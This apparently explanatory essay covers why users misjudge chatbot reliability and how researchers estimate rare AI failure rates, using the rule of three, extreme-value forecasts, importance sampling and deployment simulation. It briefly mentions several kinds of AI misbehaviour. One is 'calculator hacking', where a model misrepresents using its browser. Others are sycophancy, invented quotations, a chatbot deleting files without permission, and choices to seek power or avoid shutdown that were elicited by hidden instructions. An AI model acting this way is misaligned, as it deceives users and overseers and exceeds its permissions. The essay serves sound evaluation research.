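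Afterwards, participants wrote down how they had decided whether to trust the answers. Their accounts differ a good deal from the log:

| | For every question | For some questions | For none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited a website other than an AI tool | 82 people | 54 people | 63 people |
| Described their own checking | 33 people said they always check | 115 said it depends | 51 did not mention checking |

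Most people say they check a chatbot's answer when something gives them a reason to, but in the log, most checked either everything or nothing. Whether the answer was right made no detectable difference to whether they looked it up. People were somewhat more likely to visit a website when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but the strongest predictor was their general trust in chatbots, with more trusting people checking less.

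If this holds outside the experiment, the people with the best opinion of a chatbot are the least likely to discover its mistakes. The direction of cause is less certain. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the six questions, so someone who had just caught three wrong answers may have reported less trust because of them. Most people who started the survey left when they learned about the browser extension. Those who stayed knew that it was logging them, and may have checked answers more than they usually do.

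Checking websites did not make participants more accurate, perhaps because the researchers wrote the questions so that common search results would point to wrong answers. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools got more answers right, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting such tools as a way of checking. But a given participant was no more accurate on questions where she consulted more AI tools than usual, so the advantage may come from the kind of person who consults them.

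F-Secure is more critical of using AI to check AI, which 35% of users in its survey had done. It argues that asking the same chatbot again can raise confidence without improving the answer, since the second reply comes from the same model. The objection is convincing when users ask the same system again, but less so when they ask a different system that searches the web. Even then, both systems may repeat the same misleading page.

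#### When an answer looks good enough

People's reasons for checking an AI system's answers affect which mistakes they find. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who answered said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Others check when the topic is important or when a mistake would embarrass them at work. F-Secure found that 47% of users do not question an answer further if it sounds right. Far fewer cited a lack of time or energy.

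Suppose a user gets 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Eight of the wrong answers look odd, and so do eight of the right ones. She checks only these 16. If she counts every unchecked answer as correct, the system seems to be right 92% of the time. If she goes only by the answers she checked, it seems to be right half the time. The true figure is 80%. Counting unchecked answers as correct is probably the more common mistake, because an answer that causes no trouble seems like a success.

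In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience of making charts asked ChatGPT to make them. They rated their confidence in the results at 3.7 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.9, although the researchers classed 42 charts as unusable or less usable. ChatGPT did not flag a problem with any of the 42. Participants said they had little intention of checking the charts, and they tended to react only after something looked wrong. Several trusted the chatbot because it could follow their instructions. A chart that follows the instructions can still be unusable, as happened when one participant asked for two variables on different axes.

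Anthropic's *AI fluency index* reports that when a conversation produced a finished item, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool, users checked facts less often than in other conversations, by 3.7 percentage points, and asked the model to explain its reasoning less often, by 3.1 points. The sample was nearly 10,000 conversations with Claude from January 2026, about 12% of which produced such an item, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index*. The analysis covers only what people typed into the chat, so it misses checks made elsewhere, such as running a program to see whether it works or comparing a document with one's own files.

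Asking users how often they have received false answers doesn't solve this problem, because they can report only the ones they noticed. This limits the survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which asks how often people received false or inaccurate responses in the past 30 days. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), which studies a chatbot that helps voters compare parties, has a similar problem. Most interviewees had some idea of the limits of such systems, but few questioned what this one told them, and none could recall a specific falsehood or case of bias. There may have been hardly any, or people who did not question the answers may have missed them.

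Warnings can help, but users may assume that an answer without one has passed a test. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a browser extension that flags risks in chatbot replies. Of 45 participants, 27 said they became more cautious or less trusting of replies when the extension was off. Five people came to trust chatbots more, and four of them attributed this to reassurance from the extension or to replies it had not flagged.

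#### Checking that stops

Some people check a system's answers at first and then stop. One respondent in a study by Kelley and colleagues said that longer use had made them more trusting, so they no longer checked the results as they had at the beginning. Early checks are useful evidence, but once they end, the user's belief rests on the tasks and the system version she tested. Later errors don't change that belief unless they cause visible trouble.

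In F-Secure's survey, 41% of people who used chatbots for many kinds of task rarely or never checked the answers, compared with 26% of those who used them for only a few. F-Secure suggests that good results in one area may make people feel that the tool is fine in general, or that people who never checked much may have felt free to use it for everything. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

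F-Secure also claims that people don't check more when the subject is sensitive, but its published figures group users by how often and how widely they use chatbots and don't show whether checking varies by subject. Some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed said they do check more on sensitive subjects, so it is unclear whether the claim is right.

### Looking for trouble

A user who suspects that her past conversations were too comfortable to reveal a chatbot's faults can go looking for them. For *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (2026), Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues asked 254 people in the United States to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Participants could talk to it freely through a tool the researchers supplied and flag anything they thought was wrong. They held 551 conversations,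 about two each.

Participants mostly probed for problems and topics connected with their everyday use. *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, an account of the study from the University of Maryland, where some of the team work, mentions searches for political favouritism and for instructions for illegal acts. Participants often failed to find the problems they had expected. On average, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had detected a problem. Those who had trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag anything.

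According to the university's account, many participants tested the chatbot with trick questions and considered it reliable if it passed. But a refusal to explain how to build a bomb is easier to notice than a slight bias in how the chatbot describes people. If the bias shows only when the same request about two different people gets different answers, one conversation may not reveal it. Tolsdorf told the university that lay users "lack effective strategies for systematically probing model limitations", at least at first.

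It is reasonable to trust a chatbot somewhat more after looking for faults and finding none. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a chatbot shows a fault in 1% of such conversations or in 10% of them. After two conversations without a fault, the probability that the rate is 1% rises from 50% to about 55%. She would need some other reason to change her mind much after two conversations, such as a belief that her questions were unusually good at exposing faults.

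Trust can also rise for good reason after someone finds a problem. A participant who expected the chatbot to be badly biased and found one minor fault has learned it is better than she feared. Tolsdorf and colleagues think it more likely that trust rises because people tend to treat the output as deliberate and reasoned rather than partly a matter of chance, and because they rely on surface signs such as how well the chatbot performs and how useful it is. If so, people rated the chatbot partly on how pleasant and helpful it was while they were testing it for something else.

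Deliberately looking for faults can therefore make people trust an AI system more or less. A skilled tester who keeps trying until the system fails will find faults that ordinary users rarely see, and she may overestimate how common they are. The people in this study usually searched briefly and found none, which made their opinion of the chatbot more favourable.

### Rare events in a small record

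People give too little weight to rare events when they learn about them from a few examples. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev had people choose between two gambles. Some participants read the possible outcomes and their odds. Others saw a button on a screen for each gamble. Each press showed one outcome drawn at random, and they could press as often as they liked before choosing a gamble for real.

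One choice was between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of those who read the odds and 28% of those who learned by pressing the buttons. People typically pressed about 15 times before choosing. Nearly half of those who pressed the risky button seven times would never have seen the large loss. Later outcomes also affected their choices more than earlier ones.

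The gamble loses 3.2 on average, only slightly more than the certain loss, so either choice is reasonable. Someone who reads that a chatbot invents a source in one answer out of ten is in the same position as the first group. A user who has instead asked it for a few sources and found them all genuine is in the second group's position, and will probably worry less about the same chatbot.

When a fault is rare, this filter makes most people think better of the system, because most small records contain no example of the fault. It has the opposite effect on a few people. A user who has met such a fault twice in her first ten conversations has an unusually bad record, and if the second fault happened yesterday, it may influence her more than all the good answers before it.

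The experiment also made learning easier than it is in ordinary use. Participants saw their gain or loss right after each press, so nobody could lose 32 without noticing, whereas a user who gets an invented source from an AI system may never find out that it was invented.

### People who leave

Most of the filters described so far make a chatbot look better than it is. *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (Denrell, 2005) describes one that works in the other direction. People avoid those they dislike. If a woman gets a bad first impression of a new neighbour because he was in a bad mood, she stays away and never learns that he is usually pleasant. A mistaken good impression leads to more contact, which corrects it. Even if first impressions are right on average, the average opinion ends up too low.

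The same mechanism applies to anything people can stop using. Suppose a chatbot answers correctly 80% of the time, and 1,000 new users learn after each answer whether it was right. Each user takes the share of correct answers she has received as the chatbot's accuracy. She leaves after three answers if at least two were wrong, and otherwise stays for good.

The chance of exactly two wrong answers in three is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%, and the chance of three is 0.2³ = 0.8%, so about 104 users leave.

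| First three answers | Users | Average belief after three answers | Average belief in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one wrong | 896 | 86% | about 80% |
| Two wrong | 96 | 33% | 33% |
| All wrong | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 80% | about 75% |

Those who leave believe on average that the chatbot is right about 31% of the time, and they get no further evidence that could change their minds. Those who stay start out too optimistic, but long use brings their estimate down to 80%. After three answers, the average belief of all 1,000 people is exactly right, at 80%. It later falls to 75% only because the optimists keep getting evidence after the pessimists have left.

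If the 104 users had to keep using the chatbot, for example because an employer required it, twenty more answers would raise their average estimate from 31% to about 74%. Denrell's argument likewise implies that unfair bad impressions should persist less often among people who can't easily avoid each other.

This assumes that users learn which answers were wrong. Suppose they notice only half of the errors, so the chatbot seems to be right 90% of the time. Only about 28 of the 1,000 users notice two or more errors in their first three answers and leave. The other users' beliefs approach 90% with long use, and the average belief is about 88%, well above the true 80%. Unnoticed errors raise the average belief more than departures lower it, so Denrell's mechanism makes the public too pessimistic about a chatbot only where users usually discover its mistakes.

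The evidence on real users who leave is indirect. F-Secure also surveyed 280 people who do not use chatbots, of whom 43% said they don't trust them and 24% cited incorrect information as a reason. Among those who cited distrust but not a lack of need, 70% said they would stay away even with a strong security guarantee. Their distrust seems stable, as Denrell's mechanism would predict. But these figures don't separate people who tried a chatbot and gave up from those who never tried one, and a security guarantee doesn't cover whether answers are correct.

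When people stop using an AI system, the group from which newcomers hear opinions also changes. Anthropic's March 2026 report found that experienced users are more likely to get successful responses from Claude. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* reports that the analysis drew on a million conversations from one week in February. It also reports that people who had used Claude for six months or longer still had an advantage after controls for the type of task, the model, the country and the use case. Anthropic attributes this advantage to habits and strategies these users have developed.

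Some of the advantage could arise without anyone learning anything. Suppose that out of 1,000 newcomers, 500 have requests that a chatbot handles correctly 90% of the time, and the other 500 have requests that it handles correctly 60% of the time. If everyone who gets two errors in their first three requests leaves, about 14 people leave the first group and 176 leave the second. The chatbot is right 75% of the time for the average newcomer and 78% for the average person who stays. Controlling for the type of task would remove part of this difference, but requests of the same type can still differ in difficulty. To separate the effect of learning from the effect of people leaving, Anthropic would need to follow the same people from their first conversations, including those who later gave up.

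### Reviews and screenshots

Most people have also seen other users' conversations with chatbots in app reviews, news stories and screenshots on social media. These reports cover far more situations than one person could encounter, but they overrepresent unusual ones because people choose whether to share their experiences. A user is more likely to post about a chatbot that invented a court case or showed unexpected brilliance than about one that provided a recipe that worked.

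Selective posting can make a rare fault look common. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation out of a thousand, and users post one in ten of the conversations that show it and one in ten thousand of the others. Posted conversations with the fault then make up 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.01% of all conversations, and posted conversations without it make up 0.999 × 0.0001, which is also about 0.01%. About half of the posted conversations show the fault, although only 0.1% of all conversations do.

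The number of reports is also a poor guide to how often a chatbot fails. A chatbot with ten million conversations a day and a fault in one out of 100,000 produces 100 faulty conversations a day, as does one with 100,000 conversations a day and a fault in one out of 1,000. If their users are equally likely to post, both chatbots will get the same number of screenshots of the fault, though the second is a hundred times more likely to show it in any one conversation. Even large public collections of chats volunteered by users are poor guides to frequency for the same reason.

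Accounts that other people share lower a reader's trust in chatbots if they describe failures and raise it if they describe impressive results. Reports of failures do not seem to be the main reason people avoid chatbots. Only 9% of the non-users in F-Secure's survey said they stayed away because they had heard negative things, although people may not remember where their distrust came from. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 84% had two or more worries about them. A user may well base her opinion of her own chatbot on what she has asked it, and her opinion of chatbots in general largely on what others have chosen to publish.

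A single report can still be valuable, because one genuine case refutes the claim that a system never invents quotations, however many other conversations contain none. A report is stronger evidence when the person shares more of the conversation. A screenshot may leave out an earlier message in which the user asked for the false statement, or hidden instructions that led to it. The man who complained about invented quotations from a PDF shared the whole conversation, so others could see what he had asked and try it themselves.

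App reviews seldom contain much detail. A one-star rating may be about a fact the AI invented, a price increase or an app that keeps crashing, and the average score combines all three. Reviews are more useful when somebody reads them for descriptions of faults. If several reviewers independently describe the same unusual failure, it probably exists, and researchers can then look for it in conversations that nobody chose to publish.

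## How many conversations it takes to see a rare failure

A user who asked about everything and checked every answer could still miss a rare fault by chance. How likely she is to miss it depends on how often it occurs and how many conversations she has. The same calculation can be run in reverse to find the highest fault rate compatible with a record of no faults.

### The chance of meeting a fault

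Suppose a system shows a fault in a share p of conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others, like separate rolls of a die. The chance that one conversation is clean is 1 − p. The chance that n conversations are all clean is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of meeting the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A user who has 200 conversations with an AI system has about an 18% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one in 1,000 conversations, because the chance of never seeing it is 0.999^200, or about 82%.

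| Fault rate | Chance of meeting it in 200 conversations | Conversations for a 50% chance | Conversations for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87% | about 70 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | about 700 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | about 7,000 | about 30,000 |

A fault that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many conversations to find.

### What a clean record rules out

The woman doesn't know p, only that she has noticed no lie in 200 conversations. If the system lied in 5% of conversations, a record like hers would be almost impossible (0.95^200 is about 0.00004). If it lied in 1%, she would have a 13% chance of such a record, so she can't rule that rate out.

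By convention, statisticians often draw the line at 5%. The highest rate that remains plausible is then the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

This is the rule of three. For 200 clean conversations, it gives an upper bound of 1.5%.

Medical researchers use the rule to estimate how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial has had it. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, while *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says its origin is unknown and dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels. For 99% confidence instead of 95%,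 the 3 becomes 4.6, which raises the woman's bound to 2.3%.

Readers can easily mistake the bound for an estimate of how often the system lies. A system that never lied would produce the same record and the same bound of 1.5%. Someone with only 40 clean conversations gets a bound of 7.5% for the same system, because she has less evidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this problem in medicine, where the rule can make a side effect seem more common than it is. Regulators still prefer the rule to calculating a frequency from the reports that doctors and patients happen to send in, which have the same weakness as screenshots of chatbots.

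The rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age or conversations of a certain kind. If 20 of the woman's conversations were about health, her bound for health advice is about 14%. (For so few conversations, the exact formula is better than 3/n, which would give 15%.)

All these bounds concern conversations she has not had yet, and they assume that the fault rate stays the same. Her claim about the past needs no bound if she has checked every conversation. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries in a city. If 99% of residents truthfully report none, there are probably very few or none, but the same report from 10% of residents leaves much more room for doubt. The woman's 200 conversations are all she has had, so if she had checked each one competently, she would know whether the chatbot had lied to her so far.

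### Conversations that resemble each other

Two hundred conversations may provide much less evidence than 200 independent trials, such as rolls of a die. If a chatbot explains one letter from an insurer correctly, it will probably explain the next one correctly too, so the second success adds less evidence than the first.

Suppose the woman's conversations fall into ten topics of 20 each, and that faults within a topic have a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure). If a fault has an overall rate of 1%, then after one faulty conversation on a topic, another conversation on that topic has about a 31% chance of showing the fault. Faults therefore cluster, as they do for the historian with her scans.

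Survey statisticians correct for bunching by calculating an effective sample size,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of conversations per topic and ρ is the correlation within a topic. Here it is 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 200 / 6.7, or about 30. The rule of three then gives a bound of 10%.

The formula was designed for averages and is only approximate for a record without any faults. It works well if the fault occurs in some topics and never in others. If 26% of all possible topics had the fault, and it appeared in 37% of conversations about those topics, the overall rate would be about 10% and the correlation about 0.3. The chance that ten randomly chosen topics would all be free of the fault is 0.74^10, or about 5%, which is the cutoff the rule of three uses. If faults are spread more evenly across topics, the true bound can be half what the formula gives, or less.

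Even 2,000 conversations on the same ten topics would raise the effective number only from 30 to 33. Spreading 200 conversations over 100 topics, two on each, would raise it to about 154 and lower the bound to about 2%. A user therefore learns more about a chatbot by trying a new kind of task than by repeating an old one.

### Faults that nobody noticed

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises against concluding anything from the absence of side effects in a trial without first asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Similarly, if a user notices only a share d of the faults she meets, the rate of noticed faults is d × p, and her upper bound on p becomes 3 / (n × d).

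Suppose the woman notices one fault in four. That rate may be too high, because she checked only about one answer in ten, so she would have to notice some faults without checking.

| Assumptions | Effective number of conversations | Upper bound on the fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent conversations, every fault noticed | 200 | 1.5% |
| Independent conversations, one fault in four noticed | 50 | 6% |
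| Ten topics with a correlation of 0.3, every fault noticed | about 30 | about 10% |
| Ten topics with a correlation of 0.3, one fault in four noticed | about 7.5 | about 40% |

The woman's record can't by itself rule out that the chatbot misleads her in 40% of conversations. Hardly anyone would believe the rate is that high, and she may have good reasons to expect a much lower one, but those reasons come from outside her record, such as from published tests or the experience of people who check more. If she could never recognise a certain kind of fault, d is zero for that fault, and she can't put a bound on its rate however many conversations she has.

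### A measured fault

OpenAI researchers have measured how often some faults occur in ChatGPT (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). One is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. They report that GPT-5.4 did this in 35.2 out of every 100,000 replies in a sample of real conversations.

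If the woman's 200 conversations contained five replies each, she would have received 1,000 replies. At a rate of 0.0352% per reply, her chance of encountering calculator hacking at least once would be 1 − 0.999648^1000, or about 30%. For a 95% chance, she would need about 8,500 replies, which would take more than two years at ten replies a day.

She might also mistake it for an ordinary search. If she noticed it one time in four, her chance of finding it in 1,000 replies would fall to about 8%, and she would need about 34,000 replies for a 95% chance.

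Developers who examine far more conversations still have to allow for missed faults. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new type of misbehaviour. By the rule of three, this would exclude a new type that occurs more often than once in about 233,000 conversations. The researchers claimed only to exclude types that occur more often than once in about 35,000, because they assumed the audit would reliably detect a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types at once. Even this weaker claim does not hold if the audit can overlook a type that appears ten times or more.

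### Rare for one user, common for a company

If a fault appears in a fraction p of replies, a user who gets n replies has a chance of about n × p of seeing it, as long as n × p is small. Suppose the fault appears in one reply out of ten million, and a user gets 1,000 replies a year. Her chance of seeing it in a given year is about 0.01%, and she would need thousands of years to have a 50% chance. A company with a billion such users sends a trillion replies a year, and about 100,000 of them contain the fault, or more than 270 a day.

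The users can therefore be right that they have never seen the fault, while the company receives new cases every day. Whether 270 cases a day matter depends on the fault. Few people will care about a wrong date, but if the system encourages someone who is considering suicide, the company can't dismiss the fault just because it is rare.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give a similar example in which a model gets a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. That averages one harmful reply a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is only 63%, and some days have two or more.

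### Forecasting beyond the sample

A company can test a new model with far more requests than any one user sends, but not with the billions it will receive after release. If a test of 1,000 requests produces no fault, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the fault rate. At that rate, a billion requests would still produce three million faulty replies.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each request by measuring the probability that it leads to the unwanted behaviour. They call this the request's elicitation probability, and it is the f(c) in the formula for the misbehaviour rate. A simple count treats a safe reply the same whether the model answers that request safely every time or only 99% of the time.

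Developers can estimate this probability by sampling many replies to the same request. They can also calculate the probability of one exact text from the probabilities the model gives to each token.

Many harmful requests have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely token at each step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Some of the increase may be false alarms, because another model judged which answers were harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests, even if every reply was harmless.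 Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge erred less often than that, at least on Olmo's replies.

#### The formula

Jones and colleagues want to predict the highest elicitation probability among n future requests. They assume that test and future requests come from the same distribution. They define Q(n) so that only one request in n has an elicitation probability of Q(n) or higher. For instance, Q(100) is the cutoff for the top 1% of requests, and Q(100,000) is the cutoff for the top 0.001%.

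To find Q(n) for large n, they first convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p, and the two logarithms spread values of p between 0 and 1 over the whole number line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, then suggests how the highest scores behave. Just as the average of many random quantities tends towards a bell curve, their maximum tends, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type.

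The chance that a Gumbel-distributed quantity exceeds x is

S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location of the distribution and β its spread. When x is large, e^(−(x − μ)/β) is a small number, and 1 − exp(−ε) is nearly equal to ε for small ε. The logarithm of S(x) is therefore close to −x/β + μ/β, a straight line. For the highest scores, this gives

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The score that one request in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so ln(1/n) = aψ + b, and

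ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

(The paper prints ln n − b here, which does not follow from its previous line.) The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to a larger n, and convert the result back with Q(n) = exp(−e^(−ψ(n))).

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% starts at an elicitation probability of one in 100 million and the top 0.1% at one in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved from eight to four, and the forecast keeps halving it:

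| Requests | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3 | Forecast |

In this invented case, the developer would almost certainly see no fault in the test, but could predict that 100,000 requests will include one that produces the fault about one in every ten times it is run.

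The choice of the Gumbel type rests partly on an analogy. Researchers have found that a language model's average error falls predictably as developers train it for longer. Jones and colleagues compare this with drawing more and more requests and keeping the most effective one, which is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes the straight line plausible, but experiments are needed to test whether the line holds for a given behaviour.

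#### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, an AI model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers made forecasts from small sets of these requests and compared the forecasts with results for much larger sets. They also tried a simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores in the small set. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

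| Forecast | Method based on the ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a chosen elicitation probability | about 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply to 10,000 to 500,000 requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The last of these forecasts uses the detection formula with a different probability for each request, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful reply can be high even if no single request is likely to produce one.

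The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is large for a forecast. Of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by 3.5 orders of magnitude or more on average. The method improved with larger tests, and 86% of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. It also underestimated the danger less often than the bell curve did, in 34% of cases rather than 72%.

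The method did better in two other settings. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and counted those that contained useful information, instead of calculating the probability of one exact text. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one request would succeed more often than not. The researchers also wrote 100,000 sets of hidden instructions for a model and tested whether any would make it choose an answer that involved seeking power or avoiding being switched off. Here the forecasts missed the highest probability by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. However, these were multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently in a real task.

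#### Where the forecasts can fail

The line is fitted to only ten scores, so a different set of test requests can give a noticeably different forecast. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the straight line begins. If a fault occurs only with unreadable scans and none of the 1,000 test requests includes one, the ten highest scores may show no sign of it.

Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when future requests differ from the test requests. In real use, people who want harmful information change their requests until one works, and ordinary users find new uses for a better model. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

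The forecasts extended at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test size. The researchers expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but going from 1,000 to a billion spans six orders, and the result would be too expensive to check. In another experiment, on choosing between two models for writing harmful requests, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, especially at longer ranges. For safety, overestimating is better than underestimating. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes models so that such forecasts describe them more accurately.

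### Sampling risky conversations more often

Williams and colleagues point out that a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. (By the detection formula, its chance of appearing is about 10%.) They suggest that future simulations oversample conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correct for the oversampling.

Suppose 1% of conversations involve unreadable files, and the system invents content in 3% of those and in no others. The true rate of invented content is then 0.03%. A developer who checks 2,000 random conversations would find 0.6 cases on average and would have a 55% chance of finding none. If she instead checks 1,000 conversations with unreadable files and 1,000 without, and finds 30 cases, the rate in her sample is 1.5%. This is 50 times the true rate, because conversations with unreadable files make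 up half of her sample but only 1% of real use.

To correct this, she gives each conversation a weight equal to its kind's share of real use divided by its share of the sample. The weight is 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 for unreadable files and 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 for everything else. The weighted rate is

(30 × 0.02 + 0 × 1.98) / 2,000 = 0.03%.

She gets the right answer, much more reliably than she would from a random sample, but she had to know in advance where the faults were. Oversampling gives a precise rate for the suspected source of trouble and tests the rest less well. If one of the 1,000 ordinary conversations had contained a fault, its weight of 1.98 would have raised the estimate to about 0.13%, more than four times as high. Even with no faults among them, the rule of three means that the rate in ordinary conversations could be as high as 0.3%, ten times the estimate.

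#### Making rare replies more likely

The same idea works for the replies to a single request. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful replies more readily. They compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and add the difference to its activity while it writes. They then sample replies from the altered copy, and give each one the weight

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the altered copy).

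The estimate is the total weight of the harmful replies divided by the number of replies. Suppose a request has only one possible harmful reply, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 5 under the copy. Among 500 replies from the copy, about 100 are harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred replies from the original model would most likely include no harmful ones.

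Angell and colleagues can keep the copy close to the original by blending the two models' probabilities or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. They report that the method matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and that it also works for invented facts and sycophancy. They checked the estimates for harmful requests against 10,000 ordinary replies per request. If the probability of a harmful reply is 1 in 10,000, a sample that size contains one on average, so the comparison is a weak test of the smallest estimates.

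#### PosteriorBench

Reweighting depends on the altered copy producing the same variety of bad replies as the original. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current methods achieve this. It used 50 million replies from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to each of 20 requests that real users had sent to a chatbot. The resulting billion replies were enough to measure almost exactly how often each behaviour occurred and to see what typical examples looked like.

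The researchers tested seven behaviours, including swearing, using a Chinese character and mentioning goblins. Most are harmless, but a simple text search can detect them without error. They chose 21 request-behaviour pairs, in which the behaviour occurred at rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They then measured how many model runs each method needed and how closely its examples of the behaviour matched real ones.

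No method produced realistic examples with little computation. Instructing the model to show the behaviour, or altering its internal activity as Angell and colleagues do, required little, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 runs and remained unlike the real examples. Training a copy on real examples gave results that kept improving and caught up after about a million runs. But collecting those examples requires running the original model until enough of them appear, which these methods are meant to avoid. More elaborate training methods from earlier research did no better overall.

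Xun and colleagues also used the altered models to estimate how often each behaviour occurs, with 960 replies per estimate. The best training result was off by a factor of about four on average, and two of the better methods based on instructions were off by a factor of about 20 to 90. When an altered model was so unlike the original that an accurate estimate would have needed more than 960 replies, the estimate was usually too low, so a developer who relies on it may think a fault is rarer than it is. The estimate is low because such a model hardly ever produces some of the bad replies that the original does. Those replies would have very large weights, like the ordinary conversations in the example with unreadable files, but most samples contain none of them.

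These results are compatible with those of Angell and colleagues, since making a model more willing to answer harmful requests may be easier than making it mention goblins naturally. In Xun and colleagues' tests, altering the model's internal activity worked for swearing on every request but never for goblins. The model was also very small, and its replies were limited to about 50 tokens. But the methods that use little compute also did poorly on two much larger models, and all methods did worse on two behaviours that needed a judge to recognise them, one of which was claiming to have a human body.

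### What a single case proves

No number of conversations without an invented quotation can prove that a chatbot never invents them, because the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate never reaches zero. One confirmed case is enough to disprove the claim.

A single case is a poor measure of how often the fault occurs. If the woman found one invented quotation among her 200 conversations, the 95% range for the rate would be about 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 36, even if her conversations were independent and she had checked them all. Two users with the same record could be using systems whose fault rates differ by a factor of 200.

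She could learn more by sending the same request again in new conversations. If three out of ten attempts produced inventions, she would know that this request fails somewhere between 7% and 65% of the time. This estimates f(c) for one context. To estimate the misbehaviour rate, she would also need to know how common such requests are and how the system handles other requests.

Some decisions can be based on a single failure, without knowing how often it happens. A user whose chatbot has once deleted files without permission may reasonably stop giving it access to them, because the harm from another loss would outweigh the benefit of access. A failure should count for less if someone found it through a long search. Jones and colleagues note that automated searches for requests that trigger a fault can find examples too rare ever to come up in practice, and can also miss examples that do come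 up.

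## Measuring behaviour on a representative sample of conversations

OpenAI has records of far more conversations than any one user has, and it has started using them to estimate misbehaviour rates before it releases a model. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues published a full account of this method, called deployment simulation, with results for four versions of the model behind ChatGPT. They measured rates for several kinds of dishonest reply, and some of their forecasts were badly wrong.

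### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps.

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close to the real product as the researchers can make them.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of fault that nobody has defined yet.
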